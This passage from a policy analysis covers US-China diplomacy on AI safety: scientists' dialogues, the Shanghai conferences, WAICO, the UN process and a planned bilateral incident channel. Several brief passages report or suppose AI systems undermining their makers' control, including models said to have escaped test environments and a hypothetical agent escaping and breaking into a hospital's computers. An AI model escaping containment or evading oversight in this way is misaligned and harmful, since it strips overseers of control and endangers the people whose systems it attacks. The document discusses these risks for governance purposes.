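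## How foreign contact shapes the work at home

Chinese officials might also hear about a dangerous model privately from another government. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Most other foreign contact on AI risk is less official and has influenced Chinese institutions for longer.

| Channel | Who attends | What has come out |
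|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, policy advisers and a few people from companies | Joint statements on extreme risk and red lines |
| Unofficial policy talks | Think tanks, academics and former officials | Mostly private discussion |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese leaders, foreign ministers, companies and scientists | An action plan, a new international organisation and company pledges |
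| World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Officials, companies and invited experts | A report on frontier safety by Chinese and foreign contributors |
| United Nations | Governments, with experts as advisers | A first global dialogue on AI governance |
| Talks with the United States | Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and their teams | A regular dialogue and a planned incident channel |

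### Scientists and unofficial talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety held their fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The signatories of its statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Concordia AI, whose founder also signed. The Shanghai Consensus calls for assurance from frontier developers that their models are safe, red lines for AI behaviour that other countries could verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design.

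The group's earlier statements had mostly treated extreme risks as a future problem. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. TC260 made a similar shift 14 months later, in version 3.0 of its framework, by treating loss of control as a present risk. The scientists may have influenced the committee, but several models had escaped from test environments in the meantime, and those escapes could explain the change on their own.

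The signatures are not binding. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese model developer StepFun, signed the call for verifiable red lines, although StepFun had not joined either version of the industry alliance's much weaker pledge.

Unofficial policy talks deal more with what governments could do. During the same week in Shanghai, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, which makes frank discussion easier but also makes the workshop's influence almost impossible to trace. The two governments took up the same subject the following year, when they agreed on an incident channel.

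Such talks can also support an official process once it exists. In October 2026, specialists met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to discuss how to run the new US-China dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Two conferences and the United Nations

The World AI Conference is where foreign scientists are most likely to meet senior Chinese officials. No official of the premier's rank attended before 2024. Safety was a fairly stable part of the programme, apart from the new plenary session in 2025. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024, and 16 of the more than 100 smaller forums in 2025.

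Chinese ministers met representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations at the 2025 conference. Judging by the official summary, they talked mostly about cooperation with developing countries and narrowing the gap in access to AI. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the summary did not emphasise it. A foreign scientist and a foreign minister could therefore leave the same conference with quite different ideas of China's priorities.

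The World Internet Conference has done less to bring frontier risk to leaders' attention. Its safety programme is useful because staff from Chinese AI companies worked with foreign researchers on its report, and writing a recommendation about capability thresholds takes more thought than listening to a speech about them.

The United Nations, China's preferred forum for AI governance, held its first Global Dialogue on the subject in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building countries' capacity to use AI, according to Graylin and colleagues. Chinese experts on catastrophic risk and many of the officials they advise are divided in the same way. So a UN process run by governments may suit Beijing's diplomacy but spend little time on frontier risk.

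### The Action Plan and the new organisation in Shanghai

At the 2025 conference China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. The safety measures that Concordia AI lists include:

- risk assessments and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
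- more spending on safety and on understanding how models work
- ways to trace misuse, and safety guidelines for open-source communities

Several of these measures would help against frontier risk. If British testers found that an open model could plan an attack on a power grid, a system for sharing threat information would let them warn Beijing before publishing. But none of the measures is specific to severe harm, and a government could carry out all of them to address only data leaks and fraud.

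The plan also has nobody to carry it out, because it appeared in the name of the conference rather than the central government and identifies no responsible ministry. Some of its ideas have advanced elsewhere. Zhou Bowen raised the mutual recognition of tests at the first meeting of TC260's safety working group eight months later, and the UN dialogue that the plan supported took place.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its aims, as announced in 2025, were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI, and coordinated governance. The announcement included only a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai and no timetable.

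A year later Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China. The 29 signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. Xi announced 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The organisation has a headquarters, but in July 2026 Alvin Graylin was still waiting for its first substantive work programme, and none of the plans announced by then dealt with frontier risk.

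Graylin writes that critics see WAICO as a rival to the UN, through which China can set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others see it as a useful source of training and computing for poorer countries, close to what the UN itself wants to fund. He thinks the critics are right about China's intent and the others are right about what WAICO offers, and he recommends that Western countries engage with it.

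Some people in Shanghai were also interested in a body that would deal with dangerous models. Several told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. WAICO could in principle take this on, but apart from China, the countries with the most experience of testing frontier models have not joined.

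### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

American officials had to push to get the two leaders to discuss AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first rebuffed the Biden administration because it resented US export controls. Chinese officials later concluded that talking had little downside. The Trump administration then dismissed AI safety altogether until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well an AI could hack.

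Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expected few concrete results on AI, and thought the American side, not the Chinese, was pressing the subject. Afterwards, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the newly announced consultation channels as uncertain. Fudan University's AI governance centre (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, with promising long-term prospects.

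The next step came during trade negotiations in Manhattan on 20 September, when Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of that discussion. By 24 September, China's commerce ministry had confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

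The Chinese and US governments announced at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and establish a channel for incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026).

The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it would matter more if someone had to decide whether an incident with an ordinary coding agent counted.

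Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, offers the most detailed Chinese view of what should follow. A person involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggests three:

1. What counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control?
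2. Which incidents must each side report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't?
3. How can China take a full part in the discussion, and how can more countries be heard?

In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also hoped to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which overlaps with the second question.

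In May, Sheehan had recommended technical talks of this kind because Chinese companies test for frontier risks much less than American ones do. He also noted that a government that explains in detail how it tests for a dangerous ability may help the other side develop that ability, so the two might have to share only fairly general information.

### Whether the November meeting took place

No public report of a separate November session had appeared by 24 November. That day, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published an essay in Caixin about what the dialogue should discuss next, and its caption still described the next round as due that month.

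Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government might count these talks as the promised round. According to the Xinhua report edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" among the areas for more cooperation.

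Bessent described a firmer result, saying that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Xinhua report mentions no such agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one goes beyond a principle that Xi had already stated many times.

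The incident channel was also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Trade officials in charge

Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of the dialogue through the existing channel for trade talks, an arrangement the commerce ministry explained in September. In October, a reporter asked when the next session would be and who would attend, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department". None of the bodies that test models or write AI standards has a publicly announced role in the dialogue.

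This gives China one senior person who can speak for it, which CnAISDA has never had. He is also the lead official on trade, so he can make a promise without first settling a dispute between the CAC and the industry ministry. But the commerce ministry has had little visible part in China's work on AI risk, and a breakdown over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. The official summary of the 6 November call between He and Bessent, in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), mentioned China's serious concern about American trade restrictions but not AI.

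An international channel for AI incidents is only as fast as the domestic reporting behind it. If an agent at a Beijing company escaped its test environment and broke into an Ohio hospital's computers, the company's engineers would probably notice first. They would have to tell a regulator, who would have to recognise the event as serious, and someone would then have to contact Washington within hours. TC260's emergency guide has no category for such an escape, and three Chinese agencies issued separate warnings about OpenClaw.

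The channel could therefore put useful pressure on China's domestic system. To keep its side of the agreement, Beijing needs to decide which incidents companies must report and who receives the reports. The NDRC asked companies in November to disclose incidents voluntarily, which is a start, though a company facing embarrassment would have good reason to wait.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

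Chinese officials are willing to discuss AI risks with the United States, but they have reacted badly to American calls to slow AI development. These calls came mostly from outside the US government. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The clearest reaction followed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that the essay warned of grave dangers and also presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance.

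The essay argues that democracies should win the race and that everyone should be more careful. To Beijing, that may sound like asking China to stay behind. Lim's explanation is that Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set the standards. In November, when the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries, Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form closed circles.

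There is also an economic reason. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, argues that China's leaders expect AI to create enough benefits for everyone, want it to spread as widely as possible, and don't accept that a lead of a few months will decide the contest. On that view, slowing down to deal with a race that China says it isn't in would delay benefits in farming and medicine.

Guo's reply addressed the motives and tone of the warning but not whether slower development would be safer. Some Chinese experts think it might be. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in Shanghai in 2025 that rapid deployment could give a company or country a temporary advantage while weakening human oversight. He also feared that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Beijing may therefore be rejecting an American request more than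 the idea that slower development is safer, although it has not proposed a slowdown itself.

### What Chinese institutions take from abroad

Foreign examples, such as the British and American AI safety institutes and the Seoul pledge, have given Chinese experts something concrete to ask for. The Chinese versions of both left out the part most likely to affect a model's release. Copying an institution's name and structure is easier than giving it power over companies that the government wants to succeed.

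Five companies joined the revised Chinese pledge in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None was a leading model developer, and Moonshot still had not signed.

Famous visitors can also help Chinese scientists get officials to listen. Before the 2025 conference, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, together with Yao and two American technology executives. He later met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries don't say which risks they discussed. Yao had influence long before Hinton came, but a Chinese scientist benefits from having a Nobel laureate who shares his worries at the meeting. The association could hurt Chinese scientists if officials come to see such worries as American fearmongering.

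Foreign technology may have changed officials' minds more than foreign visitors did. Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Mythos. Some officials treated it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

Analysts disagree about which dangers the two countries could most easily work on together. Graylin thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far, and sees better prospects for cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Sheehan has tentatively suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists, which would make even that cooperation harder. Gewirtz rejected this suggestion, arguing that the Party constantly plans for the worst case. Xi's words in Shenzhen count somewhat against Graylin's view, because the only AI risk he named concerned human control.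 But human control is also an old slogan, and agreeing to it requires no concessions.

### The blacklisted academy and other obstacles

American law complicates cooperation with BAAI, the Beijing academy, which has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. An American generally needs a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Published research is exempt. An American tester could discuss a public paper with BAAI's staff, but might need a licence to give them an unpublished set of tests for biological weapons risk. Many institutions would rather avoid any exchange that might require a licence.

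The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from such lists. Alibaba and Tencent are both lobbying against their designations, and his Chinese contacts described delisting as an easy way to show good faith. Sceptics answer that delisting would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin favours a conditional trial with a few companies in less sensitive fields, because Washington could reverse it. Delisting BAAI would help safety research more than delisting Alibaba or Tencent, but it might be harder politically because BAAI also builds advanced models.

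The dispute over chips is larger. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new rules to test the improved relations. Bessent announced the agreement on military AI and, in the same interview, called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

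Many of the people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. American sceptics have similar doubts about China and fear that a joint safety standard could make censorship seem respectable.

One proposal from the Shanghai meetings is meant to work without trust between the United States and China. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement gave the American and Soviet navies common rules for avoiding collisions while their countries remained enemies. The equivalent for AI would be a shared list of incident types, a standard reporting form and agreed thresholds for issuing an alert. Each country could keep its own laws. Graylin doubts that the United States has either the officials to run such an arrangement or the political support to sustain it. China has named a vice premier to lead its side but has not said which institution would respond to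 an alert.
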